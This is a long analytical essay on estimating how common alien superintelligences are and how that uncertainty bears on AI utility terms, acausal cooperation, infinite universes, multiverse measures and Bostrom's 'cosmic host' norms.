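An improbable hypothesis can dominate the expected number of superintelligences even if no Pascal's mugger proposes it. Suppose we add to the first prior, which has a mean of 2 × 10^7 per Hubble volume, a 10^−16 chance that superintelligences arise in some unknown form of matter at a density of 10^30 per Hubble volume. This hypothesis adds 10^14 to the mean, five million times the contribution of everything else, but it adds at most 10^−16 to the expected fraction of volumes that contain a superintelligence.

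SIA makes this worse because it also multiplies the tiny probability by the huge number of observers. If the new hypothesis made civilisations like ours proportionally more common, someone who uses SIA would become almost certain of it. The empty sky would count against it only if some of these superintelligences expanded.

Making extreme densities less probable helps only if their probability falls fast enough. If each order of magnitude is a tenth as probable as the one below it, each adds the same amount to the mean, and the mean is infinite if density has no upper limit. The St Petersburg gamble has the same structure. It pays 2 units with a probability of a half, 4 with a quarter, 8 with an eighth and so on, so each possible result adds one unit to the expected payoff.

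One proposed remedy is the leverage penalty, which lowers the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people it would put in our power. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Robin Hanson proposed it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the problem, criticised it because it could penalise hypotheses that are probable enough to take seriously. It also fits aggregated terms poorly. The penalty makes sense if it would be an astonishing coincidence for us to be the ones with power over so many others, but our position would be ordinary in a universe with many superintelligences that all influence one another through similar bargains.

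Another reply is that refusing the mugger might bring an equally vast reward from someone else, so the tiny probabilities cancel out. That may work for Pascal, who has no reason to think magicians prefer generous people. It works less well for a term that counts tokens. Crowded universes contain more tokens, and the AI has no matching reason to expect trade to reduce their number.

### Reporting a range of priors

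If several priors seem reasonable, the simplest response is to repeat the calculation with each. The Center on Long-Term Risk used three priors for the number of hard steps. Before considering any observations, it put the probability that light from expanding civilisations already fills all of space at 16 per cent on the pessimistic prior, 26 per cent on the balanced one and 44 per cent on the optimistic one.

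Calculating the expected fraction under several priors shows which assumptions matter. In the worked example, the log-uniform priors with different lower limits and the prior that gives common life a probability of one half produce expected fractions from 0.5 to 50 per cent. If an AI with a γ of 0.1 had to choose without knowing λ, the most it would give up is between 0.05 and 4.7 per cent of its resources, depending on the prior. That range is wide for a practical decision, but far narrower than the range of 210 orders of magnitude in λ.

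The main objection to using a range of priors is that someone still has to choose which ones to include, and a narrow selection can make a result look more reliable than it is. A range also doesn't settle what to do when an option is good on one prior and bad on another. An agent that must act could average the priors, but the average is itself a single prior, and its weights need to be justified too.

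### Imprecise probabilities

Some philosophers would refuse to average, because they think a person with very little evidence should have a set of probabilities for a hypothesis, called imprecise probabilities, rather than one exact probability. The case for imprecise probabilities is strong here. Chemistry and biology give us no basis for choosing whether the prior on λ should end at 10^−200 or 10^−2000, so picking one limit would express a confidence that nobody has.

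It is difficult to decide how to act on a set of probabilities. A permissive rule allows any option that is best on at least one of them. Suppose the probability that λ is above 1 runs from 0.5 per cent, on the prior that extends to 10^−2000, to 90 per cent, with the cap at 10 and SIA. One bet pays £15 if λ is above 1 and loses £10 otherwise. A second bet loses £10 if λ is above 1 and pays £15 otherwise. Each bet has a negative expected value somewhere in the range, so the rule allows a person to refuse the first and later refuse the second, even though taking both guarantees a gain of £5. Critics conclude that rational people need exact probabilities, at least for making decisions. Defenders can answer that the person should evaluate the two bets as one plan, which requires knowing in advance that both will be offered.

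A cautious rule instead chooses the option whose worst expected value is highest. It gives definite answers and rejects neither bet when the two are offered together. However, whether the agent pays for tokens then depends on the most pessimistic prior in the set, and there is always a more pessimistic one. A log-uniform prior that extends down to 10^(−1,000,000) gives an expected fraction of about 0.001 per cent. Without an agreed lower limit, the cautious agent ends up ignoring distant superintelligences altogether, and not knowing their density is weak grounds for doing so.

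### Putting a maximum on the term

A maximum prevents huge totals from dominating the result, but it creates other problems. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates the choice of whether to set one with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the number of years by ten if the person accepts a 0.1 per cent reduction in the probability of getting them. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability below one in 10^21, and dies that night.

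Any theory of how to value risky options must therefore be reckless, be timid, or allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. A reckless theory gives up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. A timid theory sometimes refuses an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight drop in probability. For someone who maximises expected value, a theory is reckless if it sets no upper limit on value and timid if it does.

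Recklessness leads to strange results even without a mugger. The St Petersburg gamble is worth more than any payoff it can produce, so someone who played it would want to exchange their winnings for another go, however much they had won.

Beckstead and Thomas object that if total value has a maximum, the value of what we do here would depend on distant events we cannot influence. If enough good things had happened in remote galaxies to bring the total close to the maximum, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have almost no value. A maximum also gives odd importance to unlikely possibilities. They imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good too. If it was, total value is already near the maximum, and helping everyone alive would add almost nothing. An act that would help only a few people, and only if a conspiracy had hidden a terrible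 past, could therefore count for more.

The strength of these objections depends on what the term measures. If it counts tokens, which have no value in themselves, an AI does no harm by losing interest in them once they are everywhere. If it adds up the welfare of distant beings, the objections apply in full. They are even stronger for suffering, since an extra year of misery does not seem to matter less just because others have already suffered.

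A maximum on one term doesn't protect the rest of the utility function. In Bostrom's formula, U1, the success of the main goal, has no maximum. An AI that wants paperclips could still be mugged by someone who promised enough paperclips.

Beckstead and Thomas also consider keeping values unlimited but ignoring the most extreme outcomes at both ends, except to break ties. Under the first prior, ignoring the top and bottom 1 per cent of the probability reduces the mean number per volume from 2 × 10^7 to about 1.7 × 10^5. Ignoring 0.1 per cent at each end reduces it only to about 1.3 × 10^7. The expected fraction of volumes changes much less, from 4.9 to 4.0 per cent with the 1 per cent threshold. The threshold is arbitrary, yet a chance just below it of creating 10^80 good lives would never be better than a chance just above it of creating one life.

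### Combining several terms

Bostrom suggests instead giving an AI several goals at once when we don't know which one to choose. He compares this to a mixture prior, which gives some probability to many kinds of hypothesis so that the AI can always learn important truths. This lowers the starting probability of each hypothesis, but a superintelligence could gather enough evidence to correct for that.

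For aggregated terms, U2 could be half the fraction of volumes with a maker plus half the share of independently originating superintelligences that are makers. In a universe of 10^203 Hubble volumes with a λ of 10^−200, the fraction has almost no weight, but the share still contributes 0.5. With a γ of 0.1, the AI would give up at most 4.8 per cent of its resources, even after it learned that life is extremely rare. At a λ of 100, it would give up at most 9 per cent. The AI would therefore still have the incentive whatever it learned, provided that someone else existed.

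Mixing goals works best when a modest amount of each good thing is enough, because dividing the resources then loses very little. Bostrom gives the example of wanting as many "duck-like" things as possible without knowing whether that means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Choosing one meaning at random gives a 50 per cent chance of producing nothing of value. Wanting both might lead the AI to build things that walk and quack, using few extra resources. The case for mixing is weaker under theories such as utilitarianism, on which every additional happy mind is worth as much as the last.

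He adds that every goal in the mixture should be harmless at worst. A mixture also weakens the perverse incentives of its parts but doesn't remove them. For example, putting half the weight on a share would still give superintelligences some reason to prevent rivals from arising.

The parts of the mixture must also be comparable in size. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if an agent uses expected utility to handle uncertainty between theories of value, giving any probability to a reckless theory makes the agent reckless too. A similar problem arises when a designer mixes terms of very different sizes. Suppose the designer gives 99.9 per cent of the weight to the share and 0.1 per cent to the total number of makers. In the universe of 10^203 Hubble volumes, the total contributes about as much as the share at a λ of 10^−200, and about 10^200 times as much at a λ of 1. To prevent this, the designer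 must cap the total before adding it to the mixture.

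## Handling infinite universes and multiverses

The calculations so far have used a finite number of Hubble volumes, but space may be infinite, in which case several of the sums no longer give an answer. Bostrom (2024) writes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that an infinite universe that is much the same everywhere on the largest scales would contain infinitely many civilisations, including infinitely many extremely advanced ones.

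The chance that a region of volume V contains at least one superintelligence is 1 − e^(−λV), where λ is the density of superintelligences. This chance approaches 1 as V grows without limit, unless λ is exactly zero.

Even in an infinite universe, the density of superintelligences determines how far apart they are. If λ, the expected number per Hubble volume, is 1, the nearest one is typically about 14 billion light-years away. If λ is 10^−200, the nearest is typically about 7 × 10^76 light-years away, and the fraction of Hubble volumes with a maker of the token is at most 10^−200, however far space extends.

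Someone who doesn't know whether space is infinite can average over both possibilities. With the log-uniform prior from 10^−200 to 10^10, the share of superintelligences that make the token has an expected weight of 7.3 per cent in a closed universe of 150,000 Hubble volumes. In an infinite universe, the expected weight is 100 per cent, provided we can define the share. If the two universes are equally likely, the average is about 54 per cent. The expected fraction of volumes is 4.9 per cent in both cases.

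Ćirković argues that the number of civilisations would be infinite even if conditions varied from place to place, as long as intelligence could arise in more than an infinitesimal part of space. The number could still be finite if civilisations became rarer with distance from us. For example, if successive shells of space around us contained on average a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of a civilisation, the total would be one. But that would put us near the centre of an extraordinary arrangement, and no observation suggests one.

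### Infinite totals

If λ is above zero, the total number of makers in an infinite universe is infinite whether one superintelligence in two makes the token or one in a billion, and adding a million more makers doesn't change that total. In a 2011 paper, Bostrom called the same problem in ethics "infinitarian paralysis". If the universe already contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, no finite good deed changes the total, so someone who cares only about the total has no reason to do anything.

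Carlsmith thinks a fairly easy solution to this problem is to value what an act adds instead of the total it leads to. Helping ten people then has the same value however many others exist. But this works only if the act makes a finite difference. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people very like you face choices very like yours. Under evidential decision theory, giving $5,000 to save a life is strong evidence that they all give too, so it counts as saving infinitely many lives. Acausal trade relies on such correlations between choices, so the solution fails for Bostrom's token scheme.

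If an AI values the total number of tokens, a plan with a 1 per cent chance of infinitely many tokens has the same infinite expected value as a plan with a 99 per cent chance. Any nonzero probability that space is infinite produces this result.

When some contributions are negative, the total may not even be clearly positive or negative infinity. Carlsmith gives the example of a world with infinitely many people at a welfare of +2 and infinitely many at −1. If we add them alternately, the total grows without limit. If we add two of the −1s after each +2, it cycles through 2, 1 and 0 forever, and with three it falls without limit. The same would happen if there were infinitely many superintelligences that would use their influence to help humans and infinitely many that would use it to harm them.

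### Shares that depend on the order

Using the share of superintelligences that make the token avoids infinite totals, but the share depends on the order in which we count them. Suppose we number infinitely many superintelligences, and the odd-numbered ones make the token. If we count in numerical order, the share approaches one half. If we count two odd-numbered ones for each even-numbered one, we still count every superintelligence, but the share approaches two thirds.

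| Order of counting | Pattern | Share that make the token |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 … | One maker, then one other | 50% |
| 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 … | Two makers, then one other | 67% |
| 1, 2, 4, 3, 6, 8 … | One maker, then two others | 33% |

Each order eventually includes every superintelligence exactly once. In a finite group, the second order would run out of makers and the remaining agents would bring the share back to 50 per cent. In an infinite group the makers never run out, so the right order can produce any share from 0 to 100 per cent.

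Carlsmith compares two infinite worlds that contain the same people. In the first, every fourth person has a good life. In the second, every second person does, including everyone who has one in the first. The second world therefore seems better. But we can pair each good life in one world with a good life in the other, and each remaining life with a remaining life, leaving nobody out. Someone who treats people as interchangeable must then call the worlds equally good. Carlsmith would rather give up that principle, although he finds it attractive. Likewise, an AI that wants to distinguish a share of 25 per cent from one of 50 per cent has to consider where the makers are as well as how many there are.

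### Averages over growing spheres

The most natural order is by distance. We calculate the share inside a sphere around the Earth and let the sphere grow. If the share converges to a number, we use that number. This is a version of expansionism, which *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* describes as adding up local value in a particular order and comparing the running totals.

In a universe that is statistically the same everywhere, the result doesn't depend on where the sphere is centred. A sphere of V Hubble volumes contains about λV superintelligences, so dividing the count by V gives λ. The share of makers also converges as the sphere grows, but the sphere may have to be enormous. Measuring a share near 50 per cent to within about half a percentage point requires roughly 10,000 superintelligences. If λ is 10^−200, a sphere containing that many would span about 10^204 Hubble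 volumes.

The same method can replace an infinite payment with a finite one. If our AI divided its 10^11 galaxies among infinitely many makers, each would get nothing, but infinitely many AIs like ours would make the same offer. Suppose there is one such AI for every million superintelligences, they all want the same token, and each gives up 10^10 galaxies. In any large sphere, that comes to 10,000 galaxies per maker. The payment depends on the ratio of two finite densities.

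Averages over spheres have costs, however:

- They ignore finite differences. If a trillion more superintelligences make the token, the share across infinite space stays the same. The AI would have a reason to trade only if its decision were linked to those of infinitely many others.
- They may never settle. Suppose space consists of shells around us, each with an outer radius ten times that of the one before, and every superintelligence makes the token in alternate shells and none does in the rest. Each shell has about 99.9 per cent of the volume inside its outer edge, so the share swings between about 99.9 and 0.1 per cent forever.
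- They may depend on whether we count by place or by time. Suppose the nth superintelligence makes its token in year n and keeps it. In any given year only finitely many have done so, which is a share of zero, yet every one of them does so eventually. Carlsmith discusses a similar case in which one person after another becomes permanently sad, and he gives priority to how each person's life goes.

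*Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* raises a further difficulty with time. In relativity, how far away in time a distant event is depends on the observer's motion, so two observers can disagree about the order in which to add events. The density λ largely avoids this because it counts every superintelligence that ever arises in a volume, whatever the date, but it assumes that this number is finite. If space lasts forever and random fluctuations occasionally assemble loose particles into a thinking brain, as some physicists think possible, they might also assemble superintelligences. Each Hubble volume would then produce infinitely many, and we would need a time limit to keep λ finite.

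### Fixed regions and nearest neighbours

Counting only a finite part of the universe makes every sum finite. Ćirković thinks we can hardly discuss infinite universes without such a limit, and proposes using the observable universe, the region whose light has had time to reach us. The drawback is that the rarity of intelligent life again affects whether there are any alien superintelligences to count. At a λ of 10^−200, the observable universe almost certainly contains none, even if infinitely many exist beyond it.

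Counting the N nearest agents, which Bostrom proposed as a way to keep trade worthwhile, avoids this problem. An infinite universe with any density of agents above zero contains N of them. But the nearest 100 are only a sample. If half of all superintelligences make the token, the share of those 100 that make it will typically be off by about five percentage points.

Either limit may work for a term that counts tokens, but it is much harder to defend for the welfare of distant beings, since a being just outside the boundary can suffer as much as one just inside.

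### Weighting places by how simple they are to describe

We can also count everyone but give most of them very little weight. Suppose the first location has a weight of 1 and each later one has half the weight of the one before. An infinite line of people with a welfare of 1 each then has a weighted total of 2, and the same line with a welfare of 2 each has a total of 4, so the better world scores higher.

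Carlsmith gives an example of how badly this rule can fail. With the same weights, if one happy person is in the second location and nobody else has any welfare, the total is 0.5. Moving that person to the first location and creating a suffering person at −1 in the fourth and every later location raises the total to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Under this rule, the change is an improvement, even though it creates infinite suffering and leaves the happy person no happier.

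A more elaborate version, UDASSA, weights observers by simplicity instead of distance. The name combines the "universal distribution", which gives simpler hypotheses more probability, with the "absolute self-selection assumption". Each observer's weight depends on the programs that would output exactly what that observer experiences. A program of L bits contributes about 2^(−L), so the shortest programs contribute the most. Supporters usually imagine a program with two parts, one that simulates a universe from its physical laws and one that finds the observer in it. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the weights of all programs sum to no more than 1, so the total stays finite even with infinitely many observers.

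Some inequality of this kind is unavoidable if the weights must add up to 1. If infinitely many observers all had the same positive weight, the total would be infinite, and if they all had zero weight, the total would be zero. But UDASSA's inequalities seem to have nothing to do with the observers themselves. Suppose a million identical people are in numbered rooms and the programs that find them differ only in the room number. The number 1 takes one binary digit and 1,000,000 takes 20, so the person in room 1 would have about 500,000 times the weight of the person in the last room. Wei Dai, who proposed UDASSA in the 1990s, has since rejected it.

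It also gives no clear answer about rare superintelligences. Stating the position of one Hubble volume among 10^200 takes about 664 binary digits, so if the program finds a superintelligence by its coordinates, the weight is around 10^−200, much like the fraction of volumes. But a short program could search through space and stop at the first superintelligence it finds. Because only the program's length matters, not its running time, that superintelligence could have a substantial weight however rare superintelligences are. No general method can compute which program is shortest, and the answer also depends on the choice of programming language.

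### SIA with infinitely many observers

Under SIA, a universe with infinitely many observers like us is infinitely more probable than any finite one. Ćirković objects that this would let us rule out a closed universe without astronomical observations. He also quotes Olum's example of a crank who believes that each planet has 10^(10^100) copies on "other planes". Under SIA, even an extremely low prior probability may not be enough to dismiss that theory, and if the crank claimed infinitely many copies, only a prior of exactly zero would be enough.

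SIA stops working once every remaining hypothesis implies infinitely many observers. Common (one civilisation per Hubble volume) and Rare (one per trillion Hubble volumes) both imply infinitely many civilisations like ours, so the ratio SIA needs is infinity divided by infinity, which gives no odds. SSA has a similar problem because the share of observers with our evidence depends on the order in which observers are counted. Under ADT, someone who adds up everyone's gains faces infinite stakes on both hypotheses.

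Ćirković suggests comparing densities of observers instead. He rewrites the story of the presumptuous philosopher so that the two theories predict different numbers of observers per cubic megaparsec, a cube with sides of about 3.3 million light-years. The same measure then applies to finite and infinite universes. He means this as a criticism of SIA, since he finds very high densities implausible, but a supporter of SIA can use the same method. Common has a trillion times the density of Rare, so SIA favours it by a trillion to one, as it did in the finite example. The earlier SIA estimates of λ therefore still hold in an infinite universe, but SIA no longer favours large universes over small ones.

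The estimator still has to decide which volume to divide the number of observers by. Ćirković compares two universes. One is uniform and ten times as wide as the part we can see. The other is a thousand times as wide as that part, but galaxies fill only a millionth of its space. Both contain the same volume of galaxies, so they have about the same number of observers. Dividing by all of space favours the uniform universe by a million to one. Dividing by the volume of regions like ours leaves the odds even, which seems right, because observers in either universe would see the same surroundings.

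### Multiverses and the choice of measure

Averaging over growing spheres works only if all the agents are in one space. A reader commenting on *On infinite ethics*, an EA Forum post, points out that expansionism assumes a particular causal structure, which we know only from observing our own universe. A multiverse may not have a single such structure.

Some theories of inflation predict a vast or infinite number of other universes. In these theories, the rapid expansion stops in some places, each of which becomes a "pocket universe", while the space between them keeps expanding and producing new pockets forever. Bostrom adds that string theory seems to allow an enormous number of vacuum states, each of which might correspond to a universe. Physical constants could therefore differ between pockets, and so could the chance that life begins. A sphere that grows inside our pocket might never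 reach another pocket.

To compare pocket universes, cosmologists need a measure, which is a rule for giving relative weights to infinitely many events. In a simplified multiverse, ten times as many new pockets form at each time step as at the one before. Half of them are fast pockets, which each produce one superintelligence after 10 steps, and half are slow pockets, which each produce one after 12.

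One measure counts every superintelligence that has arisen before a cut-off date, then moves that date further into the future. The slow pockets that count always formed at least two steps earlier than the youngest fast pockets that count, when there were only a hundredth as many pockets. About 99 per cent of the superintelligences are therefore from fast pockets, however late the cut-off. Another measure takes the pockets in the order they formed and counts everything that ever happens in each, so 50 per cent of the superintelligences are from fast pockets. If superintelligences from fast and slow pockets want different things, the choice of measure determines whether the preferences of those from fast pockets dominate.

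With real inflation the difference could be far more extreme. If the volume of inflating space doubled every 10^−37 seconds, a head start of one second would multiply the number by 2^(10^37) under the cut-off measure. Cosmologists call this the youngness paradox. Nearly every civilisation would be the first in its pocket, so an empty sky would no longer show that expanding civilisations are rare. The same measure predicts that our universe should be much younger than it is, which is a strong reason to reject it. Other measures use the amount of expansion instead of clock time, or count only the contents of the region one observer could ever see. Cosmologists have not agreed on which measure to use.

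The measure also affects terms that count whole universes. Ćirković cites an estimate by the physicist Roger Penrose that there is one universe like ours for every 10^(10^123) uninhabitable ones. If only universes like ours can produce superintelligences, the fraction of universes that contain a maker is too small to influence any decision. The share of superintelligences that make the token could still be anywhere from 0 to 1, but we would need a measure to define it.

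### Many-worlds quantum mechanics

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. A branch's weight is the probability that ordinary quantum mechanics gives that outcome. If life has any chance of arising, it arises in some branches, even in a small universe.

Bostrom points out that the many-worlds interpretation may not change the expected amount of advanced intelligence. In the closed universe of 150,000 Hubble volumes with a λ of 10^−200, if there is only one branch, the chance that it contains a superintelligence is about 1.5 × 10^−195. Under many-worlds, superintelligences certainly exist, but the branches containing them have a total weight of about 1.5 × 10^−195. An agent that multiplies value by branch weight should make the same decisions in both cases.

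This also weakens one of Ćirković's objections to SIA. He argues that SIA favours many-worlds over other interpretations because many-worlds implies more observers, and that SIA also favours unusually crowded branches. If we count observers by branch weight, many-worlds has no more observers than a single-branch theory has on average, so SIA doesn't favour it.

Many-worlds does change some quantities, though. Bostrom imagines that a fair quantum coin determines whether a simulator arises who would create vast numbers of simulated people. Suppose the simulator would make a million simulated copies of someone who also exists once outside the simulation however the coin lands. With a single branch and without SIA, the probability that this person is simulated is about 50 per cent. Under many-worlds, the simulated copies have a total weight of 500,000 and the originals a total weight of 1, so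 the probability is 99.9998 per cent. Using SIA without many-worlds gives the same figure.

A share of superintelligences can change even more. In the closed universe above, if the AI calculates the share in each branch and averages over branches, counting empty ones as zero, the weight is about 1.5 × 10^−195. If it calculates a single share for the superintelligences across all branches, the weight is 1. Programmers who wanted such a term would have to specify which calculation to use.

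### Simulators

A superintelligence could also exist outside the space we see. Bostrom includes simulators in the "cosmic host", his term for any agents whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. If we are in a computer simulation, at least one simulator exists, however rare life is in the simulated universe.

If life is rarer, we aren't necessarily less likely to be simulated. Suppose a fraction f_super of intelligent species build one superintelligence each, and each superintelligence simulates M civilisations like ours on average. There are then f_super × M simulated civilisations for every unsimulated one. If f_super is 0.1 and M is 1,000, the ratio is 100 to 1, whether life starts on every planet or on one in 10^100. The ratio is irrelevant only if no superintelligence ever exists. But nobody knows M, and it could be zero if superintelligences have no interest in such simulations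 or consider them wrong.

Carlsmith also warns against relying on estimates of advanced civilisations' computing power. If we are simulated, what we know about physics comes from inside the simulation and may not apply outside it. He prefers an argument that doesn't depend on such estimates, and concludes that we should be confident that either simulated beings like us don't greatly outnumber unsimulated ones, or we are simulated.

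The simulation hypothesis affects the expected weight mainly by raising the probability that a superintelligence exists. If we give the hypothesis a 10 per cent probability and assume that the simulators are superintelligent, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence exists, even if λ is 10^−200 and our space is finite. The hypothesis does not increase the fraction of Hubble volumes in our space that contain one. The simulators may also be able to reach us physically, so cooperation with them need not be acausal.

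### What an estimator can still report

In an infinite universe that is much the same everywhere, most of the quantities an estimator needs are still finite. Averaging over larger and larger spheres gives each term the same weight as in the hypothetical universe of 10^203 Hubble volumes. The exception is the total number of makers, which is infinite at any density above zero, so an estimator can use the average number of makers per Hubble volume instead.

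An estimator can report the density and the share, state the order of counting used, and give separate results for finite and infinite space. For a multiverse, the report should also name the measure and show how the answer changes under another reasonable one. If no measure seems defensible, the estimator can still give results for our own pocket universe.

Some plans can be compared without any of these averages. If every superintelligence that makes the token under plan A also makes it under plan B, and infinitely many others make it only under plan B, then plan B produces more tokens in every large enough sphere, wherever its centre is. An AI that wants tokens can therefore prefer plan B even though both totals are infinite.

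## Using the estimate: cooperation, norms and the value of the future

Different arguments sum different quantities over distant agents, so uncertainty about the density, λ, can determine one argument's conclusion and barely affect another's. The table compares four of these arguments.

| Argument | What it needs to know | Effect of a lower density |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with agents who choose alike | Whether there are enough such agents, then what share of them holds each set of values | None, until too few are left |
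| Norms of the most powerful agents | Whether any exist, then each one's share of the influence | Small, if space may be infinite |
| Average theories of value | The number of distant beings and their average welfare | None, until too few are left |
| Displacement of aliens | The density of expanding civilisations | Fewer aliens lose space to us |

### Cooperating with agents who choose alike

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the term superrationality for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma because the other player reasons as you do. Oesterheld applied it to a very large universe, in which some distant agents probably make decisions much as we do but have different values. If we care about what happens where they live, we can take their values into account here, which makes it more likely that they take ours into account there. This idea is called evidential cooperation in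 large worlds (ECL) in the EA Forum's entry of that name.

ECL requires only that the agents' choices be correlated, whereas Bostrom's token scheme requires each side to work out what the other would give in return. Oesterheld explains in *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse wide*, a LessWrong post about his paper, that the agents we help need not be the ones who help us. For example, species A may be able to help only B, B only C, and C only A. If all three reason alike, A's helping B is evidence that C will help A, so A has a reason to help B without anyone needing to check afterwards who helped.

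The correlation with any one distant agent may be very weak, which is why the argument needs many of them. Suppose there are M agents with values A and M with values B. Each can pursue its own values, which is worth 1 by those values and nothing by the others, or choose a compromise worth 0.8 by both. If an A agent's choice of the compromise raises the probability that each other agent does the same by c, its expected gain is

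0.8cM − 0.2 − 0.2c(M − 1)

The first term is what the B agents add for A, the second is the agent's own loss, and the third is the loss from other A agents who also compromise. If c is one in a million, the gain is positive only when there are more than about 333,000 agents of each kind.

With enough agents, the 0.2 that the agent itself gives up becomes negligible. The compromise is then worth choosing for A whenever there is more than one B agent for every four A agents. Multiplying both populations by ten, or by 10^100, doesn't change this.

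In the hypothetical universe of 10^203 Hubble volumes, a λ of 10^−200 gives 1,000 superintelligences. If they are split evenly between two sets of values, the correlation c must be above about one in 1,500. A λ of 10^−190 gives 10^13 superintelligences, so a correlation ten billion times weaker is enough. An infinite universe contains enough agents at any density above zero, although we have to compare averages because the totals are infinite. Civilisations at our own stage may also choose as we do, so the relevant number can be larger than the number of superintelligences.

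### Choosing the compromise

Agents who want to cooperate without talking to each other still have to agree on how much each set of values should count. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats this as a bargaining problem in which nobody knows exactly what the others want or can do. He shows that all the cooperators must maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions to reach a Pareto optimal outcome, in which no party can be made better off without making another worse off.

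Two agents must use the same weights, or they waste something both could have used. Suppose one agent gives A twice the weight of B, so it stops trading A for B when giving up one more unit of A would yield only two units of B. The other weights them equally, so it stops when giving up one unit of B would yield one unit of A. If the first agent then gives up a unit of A and the second gives up a unit of B, the total amount of A stays the same and there is one more unit of B.

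One could set the weights by normalising the utility functions, for example by rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, and then adding them up. Treutlein argues against this method because it can leave some agents worse off than if they had never cooperated. If A agents control 90 per cent of all resources, and a unit of resources produces slightly more normalised utility when spent on B, maximising the equally weighted sum would direct all resources to B, and the A agents would have no reason to take part.

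Treutlein suggests that the agents might settle on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. This solution could be a Schelling point, an option that agents choose because they expect others to choose it too. He also shows that it is a dependency equilibrium, in which each agent's choice is best given what that choice indicates about the others' choices.

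In a simple case, the Nash solution depends only on shares. Suppose n agents divide a fixed surplus, a fraction p of them hold values A, and each agent's gain is proportional to what its values receive. If A receives a fraction x, the product of the gains is proportional to

x^(pn) × (1 − x)^((1−p)n)

This is largest at x = p for any n. If 30 per cent of the agents hold values A, those values get 30 per cent of the surplus, whether there are a thousand agents or 10^205. A change in λ affects the compromise only if it changes the mix of values, for instance because crowding favours civilisations that want to expand.

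All of this depends on treating a choice as evidence about other choices. Someone who counts only what an act causes would lose 0.2 by compromising and gain nothing. Even for an evidential decision theorist, humans' choices may correlate far less with those of superintelligences than with each other, because humans and superintelligences differ so much in what they know and how they reason. Each group's contribution depends on its size, its correlation with us and its power to help. A superintelligence a million times as powerful as one of our peers, but a million times less correlated with us, would count the same as that peer.

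The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists papers from 2023 onwards that examine such asymmetric cases and whether our choices are analogous to those of AIs. According to the same page, ECL is not currently one of the organisation's research priorities.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom argues that we may have reason to follow norms set by the cosmic host, the agents whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. His argument depends on at least one such agent existing. He thinks one probably does, because it could exist in any of several independent ways. He lists a very large universe, a multiverse, a simulation, a divine being, and superintelligences that humans may create.

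The conclusion is less sensitive to λ because there are several ways for superintelligences to exist. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that space is infinite, and that it contains 150,000 Hubble volumes if it is finite. Suppose also that there is an independent 10 per cent chance that superintelligences are simulating us. If λ is 10^−200, the probability that at least one superintelligence exists is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55 per cent. Increasing λ by 200 orders of magnitude, to 1, raises the probability to practically 100 per cent, which is less than double.

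Density matters more to how the host could use its influence. If superintelligences arise at about the same time as we do and expand as far as they can, the probability that at least one can reach a given place is about 1 − e^(−1.5λ). This is almost 1 when λ is 100, but only about 1.5 × 10^−200 when λ is 10^−200. In the sparse case, the host would have to rely on indirect influence. It could reward or penalise us in places that it controls and we care about, depending on what it predicts we will do here. Bostrom also thinks its members could coordinate by modelling each other's choices.

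### What cosmic norms could require

A host might consist of agents who fight each other, ignore each other or cooperate closely. Bostrom describes several ways they could come to share norms. Advanced civilisations might develop similar preferences once they have AI advisers and can redesign themselves. Even AIs whose creators failed to give them the intended goals might end up with similar unintended ones. Agents with opposed goals might still support a common rule, as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

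He gives prudential and moral reasons for respecting such norms. Following them may bring us better treatment. Morality may consist partly of norms like these, or the host may know more about moral truth than we do. We may also owe others some deference, just as a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment may have reason to leave the window open if everyone else wants it open.

Bostrom lists several voting rules that could determine how much say each civilisation should have. These include one vote per person, per country, per civilisation, per joule of free energy or per computing operation. Other rules give more votes to earlier civilisations, to more powerful ones or to those with certain kinds of preferences. He says we should not pick the rule we find fairest and insist on it.

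Giving each civilisation one vote can produce a very different result from giving each person one vote. In a hypothetical host of 100 civilisations, 90 stay at home with 10^10 members each, and 10 expand until they have 10^20 members each. The 90 have nine tenths of the votes under the first rule but less than a billionth under the second. If there were ten times as many civilisations of both types, these shares would stay the same, but our share as a newcomer with a single vote would fall to about a tenth of what it was.

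Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that building a superintelligence the way other civilisations do would be fair to everyone, even though it would add one more agent with goals drawn from the same distribution. The host may not consist only of AIs built by species like ours, and its norms may not reflect a simple count of preferences. Goals can also refer to the agent that holds them. If every existing superintelligence wants high reward for itself, adding another that wants high reward for itself does not help the others get what they want.

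Bostrom suggests that the host may care more about whether a new AI is cooperative than about what exactly it wants. Human values may be an advantage, because satisfying them takes few resources. Most people would much rather be certain of using one galaxy than have a 1 per cent chance of using a hundred. An AI with human values might therefore be easier to cooperate with than one that wants unlimited resources.

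He infers that the host may want us to build superintelligence, and may dislike delays that make it much more likely we never do. The host's reason would be that a superintelligence could discover cosmic norms and enforce them across a region that humans cannot affect. This reason seems stronger if superintelligences are rare. In a crowded universe, others would soon reach our region anyway, so the host would lose less if we never built one.

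### Where the argument for cosmic norms could fail

For the argument to work, advanced agents must exist, be rational in a way that lets us predict them, be able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about places far from home. Those preferences must give us reasons to act, and we or our AIs must be able to discover them. A larger λ makes existence more likely but does little to make the other steps more likely. In the example above, certainty that the host exists would less than double the probability that the whole argument holds, while a 1 per cent probability at any later step would reduce it a hundredfold.

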